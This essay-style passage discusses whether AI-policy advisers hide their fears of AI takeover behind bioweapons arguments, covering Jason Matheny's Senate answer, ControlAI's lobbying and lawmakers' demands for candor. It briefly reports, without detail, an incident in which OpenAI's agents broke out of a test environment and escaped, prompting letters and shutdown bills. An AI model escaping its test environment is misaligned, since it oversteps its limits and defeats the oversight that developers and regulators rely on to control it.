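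Fewer accounts of the guarded approach have been published, since people who are careful with officials tend to be careful in print too. The most detailed came in 2023 from a commenter in the forum thread under Leahy and Gabe's accusation, who had talked to a number of policy staff while evaluating grants. The commenter said many of them promoted rules for frontier AI by arguing that it might help someone make a biological weapon. They believed this, but were more worried that AI itself might take over. They chose the bioweapons argument because it was easier to defend and they thought it more likely to get the rules passed.

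The participant did not call this lying, but thought it was a serious problem if the people best placed to warn a government kept their main fear to themselves. The participant also admitted to having far less experience of government than the staff, who might be right that talking about superintelligence would discredit them. The evidence for that was a second-hand anecdote about one person in Washington who lost standing after revealing a serious concern about AI takeover.

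Bioweapons are a real danger, and officials who already work on them know how to use information about them. The IST survey suggests that many national security professionals would find misuse a more natural concern than an AI takeover. An adviser who gets a testing law passed by citing misuse may also reduce the risk of a takeover, if the tests cover both.

The two dangers need different remedies, though. A company can largely prevent criminals from misusing a model by refusing to release it, but that may not help if the model acts on its own. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. A senator who has heard only about bioweapons could reasonably believe that an unreleased model is safe.

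Soares also objects that changing the subject uses up credibility. An adviser who spends a year talking about bioweapons and then says that everyone may die will have to explain why she didn't mention it before.

Some people hold back because they don't want a badly designed halt. A commenter under *A case for courage*, who sided with those putting the chance of catastrophe nearer 25 than 90 percent, thought a movement to stop AI could make many situations much worse. He therefore felt he couldn't honestly say that the race was ridiculous and should stop without specifying what he wanted instead. Another reader answered that many people privately wish the race would stop but tell outsiders only that stopping is naive. The first commenter agreed that this was an easy mistake, said he had sometimes made it, and planned to say more consistently that he wished people wouldn't race.

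### Newcomers who spoil a proposal

The same 2023 account explains why established advisers worry about beginners. Suppose some enthusiastic newcomers get a meeting with congressional staff and propose a licensing system for AI. They don't know which coalitions matter or what is feasible. The staff are polite, then laugh about it with colleagues. Six months later an established think tank proposes almost the same system, but people already associate the idea with fools. Even a staffer who thinks it is good may hesitate to support it because her colleagues laughed at it.

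Advisers who fear this prefer newcomers with experience and good manners, and may press them to avoid topics that sound like science fiction. If everyone follows this advice, nobody mentions superintelligence and it stays outside the Overton window. One adviser in the same account instead wanted a new organisation that would deliberately not coordinate its message with the adviser's own.

ControlAI's experience offers some reassurance, since García Martínez started with no contacts in Parliament and Ishual came to lobbying from technical research. But García Martínez also warns that parliamentarians are too polite to tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time, so someone who had spoiled a proposal would be among the last to know. She therefore trusts only actions, such as signing or making an introduction. Her advice on avoiding such mistakes is mostly practical. She recalls a man whose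 meeting started late because security staff had found a can of chickpeas in his bag, and she recommends wearing a suit.

### Jason Matheny's "I don't know"

Defenders of reticence usually say that an adviser who leaves out her fears would still state them if someone asked. Participants in the 2023 thread tested this claim against a video of a Senate exchange.

On 8 March 2023, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4, Jason Matheny testified at a Senate homeland security committee hearing on AI. Matheny headed RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, and a commenter on the forum described him as one of the most powerful people in AI policy. According to the commenter's transcription, which paraphrases slightly, Senator Gary Peters ended the hearing by mentioning experts' catastrophic projections about AGI and asking what risk it posed and how likely that was to matter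 in the near future. Matheny joked that his last words were typically "I don't know" and called it "a really difficult question". He then said there were useful things to do whether AGI was nearer or farther than people thought, and suggested standards with outside tests and audits, and monitoring supply chains to show where large amounts of computing power were going.

The commenter thought the answer did not reflect what Matheny believed and would leave people badly mistaken about what experts think. But the commenter had described Peters's question as asking how concerned people should be about catastrophic risks from AI. The actual question was less direct, and half of it was about timing.

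There is a good case for taking Matheny at his word:

- Nobody knew in March 2023 when AGI would arrive, and experts disagreed enormously about the danger.
- He didn't say that the risk was low, or that the projections Peters mentioned were wrong.
- The measures he recommended are ones that people worried about a takeover also support, and they make little sense if AGI is harmless.
- The senator had announced that this was the last question, so there was little time for a longer answer.

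The case against is that "I don't know" can describe very different states of mind. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe between 5 and 50 percent doesn't know the answer, and neither does someone who has never thought about it. Matheny had thought about such things, having published a journal article in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. If he had a rough estimate, he could have given it and still been honest about his uncertainty. Whether omitting it would be dishonest depends on what he believed, and the commenter inferred this without citing any statement by him. Another participant was somewhat disappointed by the answer but thought it a stretch to call it a lie.

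The exchange therefore can't show that Matheny hid anything, but Senator Peters asked an expert directly about catastrophic risk and came away without learning whether the expert was worried. Peters could have followed up by asking for a range, as the senators who questioned Altman two months later followed up by asking again about his worst fear.

### What lawmakers say they need

In 2025, after Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control, an interviewer asked him whether the American government could pause AI development if things seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Soares's friends considered this a bad sign, but Soares was encouraged that Vance was engaging with the real problem. Vance had named what he needed advice on, and he could get that advice from a researcher who has thought about how countries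 could verify a halt, but not from one who discusses only bioweapons.

Lawmakers also need practical steps they can take soon. One British parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" After that, she began presenting possible next steps earlier in her meetings. Reticent advisers are often good at suggesting such steps because they spend their time on bills that might pass, and an official with a staff of three may get more from a workable draft than from a frank estimate of the risk of catastrophe. But an adviser can provide both. In March 2026, Sobel, who supported ControlAI's campaign, drafted an amendment with the group's help that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. About ten MPs from three parties joined him.

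In 2026 officials themselves began to ask for more candor. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* quotes a complaint from the campaign's side that governments were far behind the companies even while "very senior figures in AI are blowing the whistle". Berger was dismayed by how little attention OpenAI's July incident received, and told Ahmed that such dangers should be "front and center of all our discourse". IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that in September Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident, writing that "the American people deserve to know the details". The same month, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Britain's AI minister to ask for an update on the escaped agents (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

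These requests concern what happened inside companies, not whether researchers privately want a halt. They came after the incident had made the news, which supports Shlegeris's view that developments in AI influence officials more than advocates do. So does *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill following OpenAI*, in which Rep. Lieu's office announced a bill that would let regulators restrict a dangerous model or order a complete shutdown. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) similarly links the American and British bills to growing fear of systems escaping human control.

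Earlier frank statements may still have affected how officials interpreted the news. Most of ControlAI's British supporters had signed before July, and Sobel's shutdown amendment came four months before the escape. Before ControlAI's campaign began, Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement about extinction from AI. Alfour worries that advocates are running short of frank statements to show lawmakers. He still shares the 2023 sentence on extinction more often than any other evidence, but he says that the people behind it have been less explicit since. If so, researchers who hold back also make it harder for other people to brief lawmakers.
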